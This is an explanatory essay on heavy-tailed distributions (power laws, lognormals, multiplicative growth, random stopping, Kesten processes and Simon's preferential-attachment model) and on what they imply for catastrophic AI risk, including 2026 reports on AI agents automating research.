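# Heavy-tailed impacts: how multiplicative growth, preferential attachment and critical dynamics produce extreme outcomes, and what this implies for catastrophic AI risk

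## What a heavy tail is, and where the three-process account comes from

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Common examples are fortunes, city populations, book sales and the areas burned by wildfires. Most cases are small, and a handful may make up much of the total. Many processes can produce this pattern, but three recur in writing about AI safety: factors that multiply one another, advantages that lead to further advantages, and systems at the boundary between order and disorder. Whether these three can also explain catastrophes depends partly on the definition of "heavy tail", a phrase people use loosely.

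### Same median, different mean

*Tail Events and Black Swans*, a companion page to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses shark attacks and wildfires to distinguish two kinds of harm. The typical case of each is fairly small. A shark can seldom attack many people at once, so even the worst attack adds little to the total number of victims. But fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the forest lost.

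A thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed collection of events can have the same median impact but very different means. In the textbook's example, the thin-tailed collection consists mostly of events with an impact between 0 and 10, with a median of 3 and a mean of about 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 leaves the median near 3 but raises the mean to about 14. Those figures imply roughly a thousand events, so the added event alone accounts for about 70% of the total harm. Someone who studied only typical events would see no difference between the two collections.

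One data point added by hand does not make a distribution heavy-tailed, of course. What matters is how probable such a point was.

### Survival functions and exponents

The survival function P(X > x) gives the probability that a quantity X exceeds a size x. For any finite quantity, it falls toward zero as x grows, but the speed of the fall varies. The usual benchmark is the exponential e^(−μx), which shrinks by the same factor with every fixed step in x. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart call a distribution heavy-tailed if the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) grows without bound for every positive μ, however small. This means the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution (the bell curve) and the exponential itself both have thin tails by this definition. Nair, Wierman and Zwart warn that five people from different fields may give five different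 definitions. Some use "heavy-tailed" interchangeably with "fat-tailed" or "long-tailed", and some use it for a narrower property such as infinite variance.

The best-known heavy tail is the power law. Its simplest version, the Pareto distribution, has a smallest value L and the survival function

P(X > x) = (L/x)^a for x ≥ L.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Each tenfold increase in size divides the probability of exceeding it by 10^a, whatever the starting size. With L = 1 and a = 2, the chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 100, and the chance of exceeding 100 is 1 in 10,000. An exponential distribution with the same mean gives a similar chance of exceeding 10, about 1 in 150, but a chance of only about 1 in 5 × 10^21 of exceeding 100.

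Many papers report the exponent of the probability density instead of the tail exponent. The density is the rate at which the survival function falls, and differentiating x^(−a) gives a multiple of x^(−(a+1)), so the density exponent is larger by one. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports density exponents, so its 2.30 for the populations of US cities corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.30.

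The exponent a determines which averages of X are finite. The k-th moment of X is the mean of X^k, and for a power law it is finite only when k is less than a. For larger k, and for k equal to a, the probabilities of huge values don't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of x^k, so the integral diverges. The mean is therefore finite only when a is greater than 1, and the variance only when a is greater than 2.

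| Tail exponent a | Finite mean? | Finite variance? | Newman's estimates, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | no | no | intensity of wars 0.80; solar flares 0.83 |
| above 1, up to 2 | yes | no | largest US fortunes 1.09; US city populations 1.30 |
| above 2 | yes | yes | sales of US bestsellers 2.51 |

Newman himself regards some of these identifications as unconfirmed, and his bestseller data cover little more than one factor of ten.

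Any list of actual wars has a finite average, even if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains that this average never becomes a reliable guide. Most samples have modest means, but occasionally one has an enormous mean, and the largest mean grows as one draws more samples.

The share of the total held by the largest cases also depends on a. For a Pareto distribution with a above 1, the top fraction p of cases holds a share p^((a−1)/a) of the total. The top fifth therefore holds 86% when a is 1.1, about 45% when a is 2, and 34% when a is 3. All three distributions are heavy-tailed, so a heavy tail alone does not mean that a few cases account for nearly everything.

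A distribution can have finite moments and still produce extreme outcomes. The lognormal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed, has only finite moments, but its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. That ratio is about 1.6 for σ = 1, about 7 for σ = 2 and about 90 for σ = 3. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes on probability, notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the lognormal looks thin-tailed at low variance and behaves like a very heavy-tailed distribution at high variance.

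Every power law in nature stops holding above some size, called the cutoff, because the system is finite or because something halts the growth. Newman gives forest fires as a possible example. Their sizes span six orders of magnitude and could follow a power law that ends in an exponential decline. War deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. Strictly speaking, a quantity with a maximum has finite moments and no heavy tail, so a claim that its mean is infinite is really about the range below the cutoff. The actual mean is finite and depends largely on the cutoff. When a is 0.5, raising the cutoff tenfold roughly triples the mean.

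### Why sums tend to a bell curve

Thin tails are seen as the usual case largely because of the central limit theorem. If we add n independent quantities from one distribution with a finite variance σ², their variances add, so the spread of the total grows as σ√n. The size of each term doesn't change, so relative to that spread it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the shape of the original distribution matters less.

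The proof of the central limit theorem uses the characteristic function, a transform of the distribution whose logarithm adds up across independent terms. When the total is centred on its mean and divided by its standard deviation, the quadratic part of the logarithm stays the same size as the number of terms grows, and the higher-order parts shrink to zero. Only the normal distribution has a characteristic function with a purely quadratic logarithm, so the total's distribution approaches the normal. Heights are roughly normal because many small influences push them up or down.

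When a is below 2, the variance is infinite and the ordinary central limit theorem no longer applies. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) compares the largest of n normal quantities, which grows only as √(log n), with the largest of n power-law quantities, which grows as n^(1/a). For a below 2, n^(1/a) grows faster than √n, so the largest term never becomes negligible. A generalized central limit theorem still applies, but the limiting distribution is itself heavy-tailed.

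Even when the variance is finite, a sum of random quantities looks normal only in the middle of its distribution. Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, adds up ten exponential quantities and finds that the total matches the normal curve well near the peak but visibly departs from it at both ends. For power laws with finite variance, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts the boundary at about √(n log n) from the mean, where n is the number of quantities added. The total looks normal within that distance but still follows the power law beyond it, where the disasters are.

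### One very large term

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses height and wealth to illustrate two ways a very large total can arise. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. But if two people picked at random have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Two terms can sum to more than x because one of them alone exceeds x, or because both exceed x/2. For a Pareto distribution with L = 1, the chance that one term exceeds x is about 2/x^a. The chance that both exceed x/2 is (2/x)^(2a), which falls much faster as x grows because the power of x in the denominator is twice as large. When a = 2 and x = 100, a single large term is about 1,250 times more likely than two terms above 50. (Other splits are possible, such as 95 and 6, but in those too one term makes up nearly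 all of the sum.) For normal quantities the comparison is reversed. By the book's figures, two independent deviations of three standard deviations are about 1,800 times more likely than one of six. The exponential distribution lies on the border between these cases, since e^(−x/2) × e^(−x/2) is exactly e^(−x).

Distributions for which a very large sum is typically due to one large term are called subexponential. In *Subexponential Distributions*, Goldie and Klüppelberg define them as those for which the probability that the sum of n independent terms exceeds x, divided by the probability that the largest term exceeds x, tends to 1 as x grows. The class includes the Pareto, the lognormal and the stretched exponential (a Weibull distribution with exponent below 1), which covers most heavy tails fitted to data. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, and *A note on limiting behaviour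 of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives cases where one term dominates the sum even though the distribution is not heavy-tailed.

This principle applies to totals that are already extreme, and does not imply that one event accounts for most of the harm in every large collection. If the mean is finite, the largest event's share of the total shrinks toward zero as independent events accumulate, though slowly when a is close to 1. The principle also assumes that the terms are independent. Vazquez gives the example of a construction project in which ten activities each run about thirty days late, for a total delay of 300 days with no dominant part. A strike that stopped every crew could cause this, but the principle does not cover that case because the delays would share a cause.

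### Tail events, tail risks and black swans

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* compares thin and heavy tails in a table labelled a caricature. Height has a thin tail, and the tallest tenth of a group has little more than a tenth of the group's total height. Musical artists' revenue has a heavy tail, and the top 1% of artists earn about 77% of the total. A single event in a heavy-tailed distribution can outweigh many others combined, and even an order-of-magnitude guess at the next event may be wrong, whereas thin-tailed events are never far above the average and their rough size is predictable.

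This works as a teaching device, but parts of it need correcting. The typical member of a Pareto distribution is a dwarf, although the table describes the typical member of a heavy-tailed group as either a giant or a dwarf. Half of all cases lie between the minimum, L, and 2^(1/a) times L, which is less than twice the minimum when a = 1.1. Earthquake magnitude, which the textbook lists among heavy-tailed quantities, has a thin tail. As Newman points out, magnitude is a logarithm, and it is the amplitude of the shaking that follows a power law. The logarithm of a power-law quantity has an exponential tail.

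The statement that "in thin-tailed distributions, tail events do not exist" is a more serious slip. A tail event is a rare event far larger than the typical one, and thin tails make such events rarer but not impossible. An exponential quantity exceeds twenty times its mean about twice in a billion draws. In the textbook's own example, human height, the tallest man on record stood 272 centimetres, against a typical 180 or so. Adding him to a thousand ordinary men, however, would raise their average height by less than a millimetre. Extreme cases of thin-tailed quantities are very unlikely to be large enough to change the total much.

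A tail risk is the possibility that a tail event will happen. The textbook measures it like the risk from any other hazard, by multiplying probability by severity, so a very unlikely but severe event can carry as much risk as a frequent small one.

Whether an event is a "black swan" depends partly on what people know. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, applies the term to an event if nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable. The textbook's looser definition is a tail event that most people could not have predicted. A great Californian earthquake is therefore a tail event but not a black swan, because everyone expects one eventually. The textbook counts COVID-19 as a black swan, even though epidemiologists had warned governments for years. Those warnings make it hard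 to see how COVID-19 could meet Taleb's stricter definition.

The slaughter of a turkey is a black swan for the turkey but routine for the butcher, and a survival function contains no information about who is surprised. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb states that black swans come from incomplete knowledge and that heavy tails only make their consequences worse. Vazquez uses "black swan" for any single term that is far larger than the rest of a sum, whether or not it surprises anyone.

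### Where the three processes come from

The three-process account comes from a 2022 series of posts on an approach its writers called pragmatic AI safety. The fourth post, which was about careers and research projects rather than disasters, listed multiplicative processes, preferential attachment and the edge of chaos as ways research can have an outsized effect, and based its advice to researchers on them. Its example of a multiplicative process was a researcher's output, which depends on time, drive, taste, computing hardware and collaborators, so superb taste yields little without time to use it. Its example of preferential attachment was early success attracting further success. It used the edge of chaos as a rule of thumb for choosing problems that are neither hopelessly confused nor already tidy, which is different from a process that generates a distribution. The post did not present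 the list as complete, and mentioned thresholds, such as tipping points and critical mass, as another source of outsized effects.

Applying the list to catastrophes requires a separate argument. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* provides part of it by arguing that multiplicative phenomena can produce heavy tails and that densely connected AI systems could let one bad decision set off a cascade of others. That is a reason to look for a heavy tail in AI harms, but it does not establish one. Establishing one requires identifying which factors multiply in an AI accident, or what makes a harm spread faster as it grows, and then showing that the growth reaches catastrophic size before a cutoff stops it. The unequal output of researchers is not evidence for any of these points.

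## Factors that multiply and growth that compounds

According to the 2022 post on pragmatic AI safety, adding three normally distributed variables gives another normal distribution, while multiplying them gives a long-tailed one. The post contains no other mathematical argument for multiplicative processes. The claim about multiplication is true for three variables but not for two, and even with three the tail is much thinner than that of a power law.

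### Products of a few factors

*On Stein's method for products of normal random variables and zero bias* (2013) gives the exact density of the product of two independent normal quantities with mean zero. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the density is K₀(|x|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. This function has a sharp peak at zero, so about 22% of products lie within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% of values of a single normal quantity. This fits the post's remark that one factor near zero makes the others nearly useless. For large x, however, K₀ falls about as fast as e^(−x). The tail is heavier than a normal tail but no heavier than an exponential one, so the product of two normals is not heavy-tailed.

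For n standard normal factors, the main term in the tail is

exp(−(n/2) · x^(2/n)).

The formula gives e^(−x) for two factors and exp(−1.5 x^(2/3)) for three. It comes from finding the most likely way for a product to reach a large value x. The density of one normal factor at u is proportional to e^(−u²/2), so the joint density of all n factors depends only on the sum of their squares, and is highest when that sum is smallest. Among combinations whose product is x, the sum is smallest when every factor has absolute value x^(1/n). The sum is then n · x^(2/n), and the exponent is minus half of that.

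*Extreme deviations and applications* (Frisch and Sornette, 1997) shows that, for a broad class of factors, extreme products come mostly from cases in which all the factors are large together. In sums of heavy-tailed quantities, by contrast, a single large term usually accounts for an extreme total.

The three-factor tail is a stretched exponential. Sornette (2007) explains in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* that such tails fall more slowly than an exponential, but all their moments are finite. For a product of independent normal factors, the moments are finite because the k-th moment of the product is the product of the factors' k-th moments, which are all finite.

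Multiplying independent standard normal variables makes extreme values more likely, even though the standard deviation stays at 1. The chance of exceeding 8 is about 1 in 10^15 for a single variable, 1 in 23,000 for a product of two and 1 in 2,000 for a product of three. But the chance that a product of three exceeds 1,000 is only about 1 in 10^66, while a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 2 exceeds 1,000 on average once in a million draws.

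Real traits such as drive or skill do not average zero. Chvoinikov and Šiaulys (2026) show in *Right-tail asymptotics for products of independent normal random variables* that when the means differ from zero, the exponent in the tail probability gains a term proportional to x^(1/n), where n is the number of factors and x is the size of their product. This term can raise the probabilities considerably at moderate sizes. The leading term stays the same, so the product still needs at least three factors to have a heavy tail.

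In practice, the spread of each factor matters more than the number of factors. Three independent factors, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, have a product with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 174. The product's distribution looks close to a bell curve over any range anyone is likely to observe. Multiplication produces very unequal results only when at least some of the factors vary a lot relative to their means.

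A product of bounded factors is itself bounded, so its distribution can be skewed without being heavy-tailed. The post lists eight factors in a researcher's impact. Suppose each is an independent score distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean product is then 1/256, about eight times the median, so impact is very unequal, but no researcher can exceed 256 times the mean.

### The risk equation

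Hazard analysts often write risk as a product too. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the equation

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Their example is a chemical plant. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals (reducing the hazard), build far from towns (reducing exposure) or give workers protective clothing (reducing vulnerability). If we multiply the three factors as numbers, the equation gives a heavy-tailed distribution of harm under some assumptions. Suppose each factor is lognormal and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of each factor's values then lie within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

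The logarithm of the harm is the sum of the three logarithms, so it is normal and the harm is lognormal. If the factors are independent, their log variances add up to 3, and the log standard deviation σ is √3, or about 1.7. For any lognormal, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and the worst 1% of events cause a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of all harm, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Factors, each with log standard deviation 1 | σ of the harm | Mean ÷ median | Harm from the worst 1% of events |
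|---|---|---|---|
| one factor | 1.0 | 1.6 | 9% |
| three, pairwise log-correlation −0.25 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 14% |
| three, independent | 1.7 | 4.5 | 28% |
| three, pairwise log-correlation 0.5 | 2.4 | 20 | 55% |
| three, perfectly correlated | 3.0 | 90 | 75% |

The correlation between factors matters at least as much as their number. Building dangerous plants far from towns makes the correlation between hazard and exposure negative, which thins the tail. The correlation would be positive if, for example, the most capable AI systems were both the most dangerous when they failed and the most widely used.

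The common shortcut of multiplying the average hazard, average exposure and average vulnerability gives the correct mean harm only if the factors are independent. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the true mean is about 4.5 times that estimate.

None of this establishes that AI harms are heavy-tailed. The calculation starts from lognormal factors, which are already heavy-tailed, and it is invalid at the top of the range because exposure cannot exceed the number of people alive and the fraction of exposed people who die cannot exceed 1. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact.

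Their extended version divides risk by the "ability to cope", which they suggest may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system. If we take the division literally and the ability to cope, C, has a positive density at zero, then the probability that C is below 1/x is roughly proportional to 1/x when x is large. That is also the probability that 1/C exceeds x, so the quotient has a power-law tail with exponent 1 and an infinite mean, whatever the other factors do. This result comes entirely from an assumption about the denominator, so it would be a mistake to infer the tail of AI harm from this equation.

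### Repeated growth and Gibrat's lognormal

So far the number of factors has been small and fixed. In a growth process, each period contributes another factor:

X_t = F_t · X_(t−1),

where X_t is the size after t periods and F_t is a random growth factor that does not depend on current size. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log X_t = log X_0 + log F_1 + … + log F_t.

If the terms are independent and have the same distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem applies to their sum, so the logarithm of size becomes approximately normal and size becomes approximately lognormal. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, credits this "law of proportionate effect" to the economist Gibrat, who published it around 1930, though Kapteyn had described an equivalent process in 1903.

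Suppose a large group of firms all start at size 1, and each year every firm either doubles or halves with equal probability. After 20 years the median firm is still at size 1, but the mean size is 1.25^20, or about 87, and a firm that doubled every year is over a million times its original size. Every firm had the same prospects, so the inequality comes entirely from luck. It keeps growing because the variance of the logarithm of firm size rises every year.

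In the same example, a lognormal distribution with the matching log variance overstates the mean, giving about 122 instead of 87. The mean depends heavily on rare sizes far above the middle, where the lognormal approximation is poor. Frisch and Sornette's result about extremes describes those sizes better. It shows that, with a fixed number of periods, the far tail depends on the largest values that a single growth factor can take.

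### A floor turns the lognormal into a power law

Champernowne, an economist trying to explain why high incomes follow a power law, changed Gibrat's process by adding a minimum income. In the version Mitzenmacher works through, people belong to income classes, each covering incomes twice as high as the class below. In each period a person moves up one class with probability 1/3 and down one with probability 2/3, except that people in the lowest class stay there instead of moving down.

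In equilibrium, as many people must move up from class k to class k + 1 as move down. One third of class k moves up and two thirds of class k + 1 moves down, so class k + 1 must hold half as many people as class k. Each doubling of income therefore halves the number of people who have at least that income:

P(X ≥ x) = m/x,

where m is the minimum income and x is the lower edge of a class. This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.

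Without the floor, the same probabilities would give Gibrat's lognormal. Incomes would drift toward zero, since moves down are twice as common as moves up, and their spread would keep growing. The floor stops the fall, and people who reach it can start to rise again. The downward drift, in turn, keeps the population as a whole from climbing without limit.

In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury solve a more general version in which each class is c times as rich as the one below. If u and d are the probabilities of moving up and down, the tail exponent is log(d/u)/log(c). If each class is twice as rich as the one below, the exponent is 1 when the probability of moving up is 1/3, rises to 2 when it is 1/5, and falls to about 0.58 when it is 2/5.

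A hard floor isn't necessary. In 1973 the mathematician Harry Kesten analysed processes of the form

X_(t+1) = A_t · X_t + B_t,

where A is a random growth factor and B is a random amount that arrives from outside, such as wages added to savings or new animals added to a herd. Sornette, in *Multiplicative processes and power laws*, gives the main requirements. The average of log A must be negative, so that sizes tend to shrink and the distribution settles down. A must sometimes exceed 1, so that runs of growth occur. And B must keep pushing sizes away from zero. The tail is then a power law whose exponent a solves

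E[A^a] = 1,

where E denotes the average.

To derive this condition, suppose that P(X > x) is C/x^a for large x. When X is very large, the addition B hardly matters, so the next value exceeds x if A · X does. For a given A, the probability of that is C · A^a/x^a. Averaging over A gives (C/x^a) · E[A^a]. If the distribution is to stay the same from one period to the next, this must equal C/x^a, so E[A^a] must equal 1. Champernowne's example satisfies the condition with a = 1, since (1/3) · 2 + (2/3) · (1/2) = 1.

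*Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* (2025) points out that the power law appears even when A and B are both light-tailed, as normally distributed quantities are. The theorem also has technical conditions, set out in *Stable limits for sums of dependent infinite variance random variables* (2009), one of which excludes growth factors whose logarithms are all multiples of a fixed step. Champernowne's doubling and halving breaks this condition. If incomes start at exactly m, they can only be m, 2m, 4m and so on, so their survival function follows the power law in steps rather than as a smooth curve.

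In *Analysis and application of multiplicative stochastic process with a sample-dependent lower bound*, Yamamoto and Yamazaki (2022) model a Japanese company's troubleshooting costs as a multiplicative process with a floor. Most of the 2,571 cases fit a lognormal distribution, but the most expensive ones, at roughly 10 to 100 times the average, are more common than that distribution predicts. They suggest that expensive cases lead to extra work, such as individual inspection, which can raise the cost but never reduce it below its starting point.

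A simple power-law fit to the costs gives a tail exponent of about 1.5, which would mean an infinite variance. Yamamoto and Yamazaki's model gives 5.3, with a finite variance. At most a few dozen cases lie in the disputed part of the tail, so the data are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. Telling lognormal tails from power laws is generally hard.

Growth also cannot continue forever. Sornette considers a process in which the growth factor falls below 1 whenever the size passes a threshold. The power law holds up to the threshold, and beyond it the tail becomes a stretched exponential.

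### Growth that stops at a random time

Many harms grow until someone stops them. A computer worm spreads until engineers patch the machines, and a fraud grows until an auditor notices. Suppose a harm starts at size 1 and grows exponentially at rate g, so its size after time t is e^(gt), and responders have a constant chance s per unit of time of ending it. The chance that the harm is still growing after time t is then e^(−st).

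The harm exceeds size x only if it grows for longer than log(x)/g. The probability of this is

P(X > x) = e^(−s · log(x)/g) = x^(−s/g).

The result is a power law with tail exponent a = s/g. Size grows exponentially with time, while the probability that growth lasts at least a given time falls exponentially, and the two exponentials combine into a power. Newman attributes this argument to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that variations of it might explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups. In the 1920s, Yule used a related model to explain the number of species in a genus as the result of growth seen at random ages.

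If a harm doubles every week and containment takes about 5 days on average, the tail exponent is 2. If containment takes about 9 days, the exponent falls to 1.1. The median harm then rises only from 1.4 to 1.9 times the starting size, but the mean rises from 2 to 11 times. Thousandfold growth becomes about 500 times more likely, going from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000. At an average of about 10 days, the exponent reaches 1 and the mean becomes infinite unless something else limits the growth.

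In this model the mean is infinite when the average containment time exceeds about 1.44 doubling times. An organisation that tracked only its typical incident would see almost no sign that it had crossed this threshold.

Random variation in the growth rate makes the tail heavier still. Mitzenmacher describes the resulting distribution, which Reed called the double Pareto: one power law holds for large sizes, another for small sizes, and they meet at a point in the middle. If the logarithm of size has an average drift g and a variance v per unit of time, the upper tail exponent is the positive solution of

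(v/2) · a² + g · a = s.

In the example with 5-day containment, suppose the weekly growth in the logarithm also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The tail exponent falls from 2 to about 1.56, and thousandfold growth becomes about 17 times as likely, even though the typical growth rate and the containment time are unchanged.

Random stopping is a special case of Kesten's process, because a reset to the starting size acts like a growth factor of zero followed by a new arrival. If a reset happens with probability p in each period and growth otherwise multiplies the size by G, Kesten's condition becomes (1 − p) · E[G^a] = 1. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) gives the history of the mechanism and extends it to growth rates that are correlated over time.

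*On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases* (Beare and Toda, 2020) tested this equation on early US case counts. By 31 March 2020, 2,121 counties had reported at least one case. The epidemic was still under way in these counties, but it had started on different dates, so their case counts had been growing for different lengths of time. The mathematics is the same as for growth that stops at random times.

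During March, cases grew by about 18% a day on average, and a county's growth rate was unrelated to the number of cases it already had. Beare and Toda estimated the distributions of growth rates and outbreak ages without using the tail of the case counts, and from these calculated a tail exponent of 0.936. A separate fit to the 6% of counties with the most cases gave 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081, so such a close match is partly luck. The test is still unusually convincing because few tests of a heavy-tail mechanism measure its inputs separately from its output.

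*Zipf's law before the monetary economy and written administration* (Watanabe, 2026) offers weaker evidence from archaeology. The volumes of 4,545 keyhole-shaped burial mounds in ancient Japan have a power-law tail with an exponent of about 1. Watanabe explains this with a model in which the groups that built the mounds grew by random factors until they stopped growing or reorganised. The model fits well, but nobody can observe how those groups grew or when they stopped. A plain lognormal distribution fits the study's 705 round mounds about as well.

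The assumption most likely to fail for catastrophes is that the chance of containment stays constant. People usually respond harder as a harm grows. Beare and Toda expected the growth of infections to slow later in the epidemic, as people took precautions and fewer remained susceptible. If the containment rate at size u is s(u), the survival function becomes

P(X > x) = exp(−∫₁ˣ s(u)/(g · u) du).

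Biró and Néda (2017), in *Unidirectional Random Growth with Resetting*, analyse a closely related model in which each reset returns the size to zero. When growth is proportional to size, a constant reset rate gives a power law, a rate that rises with the logarithm of size gives a lognormal distribution, and a rate that rises in proportion to size gives a gamma distribution, which has an exponential tail. Every case in the table below starts with a containment rate of twice the growth rate.

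| Containment rate as the harm grows | Tail | Chance of thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| constant | power law with exponent 2 | 1 in a million |
| rises by its starting value with each tenfold growth | like a lognormal | 1 in 10^15 |
| rises in proportion to size | exponential | effectively zero |
| halves with each tenfold growth | some harms never stop | about 1 in 335 |

The last row is the most worrying because it covers responders who become less effective as a harm grows. This can happen, for example, if an epidemic fills the hospitals or an attack disables the systems people use to fight it. In this example, about 1 harm in 770 escapes containment and grows until it runs out of victims or resources. That is worse than any power law with a positive exponent, because the survival function levels off above zero instead of continuing to fall.

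Estimates of the tail of AI incidents therefore need data on how containment changes with incident size. An average containment time, taken mostly from small incidents, can't distinguish these four cases.

### Does AI progress compound?

AI research may be a compounding process, since AI systems now help to build their successors. Better AI increases the amount of research done, but progress won't necessarily speed up, because further improvements may also become harder to find.

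Suppose each doubling of AI capability multiplies the speed of research by 2^p, but the next doubling requires 2^q times as much work as the last. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of 2^(q−p). If p is greater than q, each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If p is smaller, AI still helps, but with this feedback alone, each doubling takes longer than the last.

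Small differences in research speed and difficulty can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If each doubling of capability makes research 1.6 times as fast and the next doubling 1.4 times as hard, each doubling takes 12.5% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, all later doublings would fit within the next seven years, and capability in this mathematical model would become infinite at the end of year eight. Physical limits would intervene before then. If the two numbers were reversed, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the one before.

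Bottlenecks can hold p down. Even if AI did 80% of research work instantly, research would be at most five times as fast if people took as long as before over the remaining 20%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists two such constraints from OpenAI's September report, tasks that are hard to automate and computing power. Progress can also be exponential without any feedback, because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Evidence of acceleration therefore has to come from results that those additions don't fully explain.

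OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The same article reports that researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of those working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

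These figures describe the inputs and process of research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), includes a figure closer to the output. It reports that the frontier models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the research group Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

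That is a difference of about 17% between two versions of an index over different periods. Meanwhile, the amount of agent work per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold in about five months. The comparison is rough, because models released in the autumn depend heavily on research done before that surge. Still, one input grew elevenfold, and the results do not yet show a similar increase.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. It could still be using AI heavily in its research, because progress does not accelerate while p is no larger than q, even if AI contributes a great deal to each improvement.

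The evidence from 2026 shows AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. It does not show that the feedback has passed the point where progress accelerates, or that this point is far away. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas. If ideas are the main bottleneck, p could rise quickly once models can supply them, and the earlier trend would give little warning.

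### Fast growth is not a heavy tail

Even clear acceleration would not make the outcomes of AI heavy-tailed. A tail describes how outcomes vary across cases, and a quantity can grow exponentially over time without varying across cases. If a hundred bank accounts start with the same balance and each earns 10% a year for 50 years, they all grow to about 117 times their original size and remain equal.

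Slow growth can produce a very heavy tail. In the random-stopping model, the tail exponent depends only on the ratio of s to g. Something that grows by 1% a year and has a 1% chance of stopping each year has a tail exponent of about 1. So does something that doubles every week and stops after about 10 days on average. The second reaches large sizes far sooner, but the final sizes have the same distribution.

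Faster AI progress therefore affects the tail of AI harms only if it changes how fast harms grow relative to how fast people contain them. If better AI let a harm double every 3.5 days instead of every 7, while people still took about 5 days to respond, the tail exponent would fall from 2 to 1. If people also used that AI to halve their response time, the exponent would stay at 2.

Uncertainty about the growth rate produces a different kind of heavy tail. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the annual logarithmic growth rate is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true rate stays constant for ten years. The forecast for the final size is then lognormal with a σ of 2, and its mean is about seven times its median. This spread comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about a single history, so a better estimate of the growth rate would narrow it. By contrast, the sizes of many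 separate incidents would still vary even if forecasters knew the growth and containment rates exactly.

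## Preferential attachment: when size attracts further growth

In the growth models of the previous section, each fortune, outbreak or fraud grows on its own. In preferential attachment, items compete for a shared stream of new units, such as citations to papers, links to web pages or customers of firms. The larger an item already is, the more likely it is to receive each new unit.

### Simon's model

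The economist Herbert Simon published the standard version in 1955. The model adds one unit at a time. With probability n, the new unit starts a new item of size 1. Otherwise the unit joins an existing item, and an item twice as large is twice as likely to receive it. One of Simon's examples was a book in progress, where each distinct word is an item and its size is the number of times it has appeared.

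When the total has reached T units, an item of size k gains the next unit with probability (1 − n)k/T. If we ignore chance, its size follows

dk/dT = (1 − n) · k/T.

The solution, for an item that appeared when the total was T₀, is

k = (T/T₀)^(1−n).

This size exceeds x only if T₀ was below T · x^(−1/(1−n)). New items appear at a steady rate, so T₀ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and T. The survival function is therefore

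P(X > x) = x^(−1/(1−n)).

The tail exponent is 1/(1 − n), which is 1.11 when n = 0.1. It is always greater than 1 and approaches 1 as new items become rarer.

Chance changes the picture at small sizes but not in the tail. In the exact solution that Simkin and Roychowdhury present, a share 1/(2 − n) of all items has size 1. The number of items of size k, divided by the number of size k − 1, is

(k − 1)/(k + 1/(1 − n)).

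For large k this ratio is close to 1 − (1 + 1/(1 − n))/k, as it would be for a power-law density with exponent 1 + 1/(1 − n). The tail exponent is one less than the density exponent, so it is 1/(1 − n), the same as before.

With n = 0.1, there is one item for every ten units, so the mean size is 10 units. But 53% of items never grow beyond their first unit, and about 1 in 2,000 exceeds 1,000 units.

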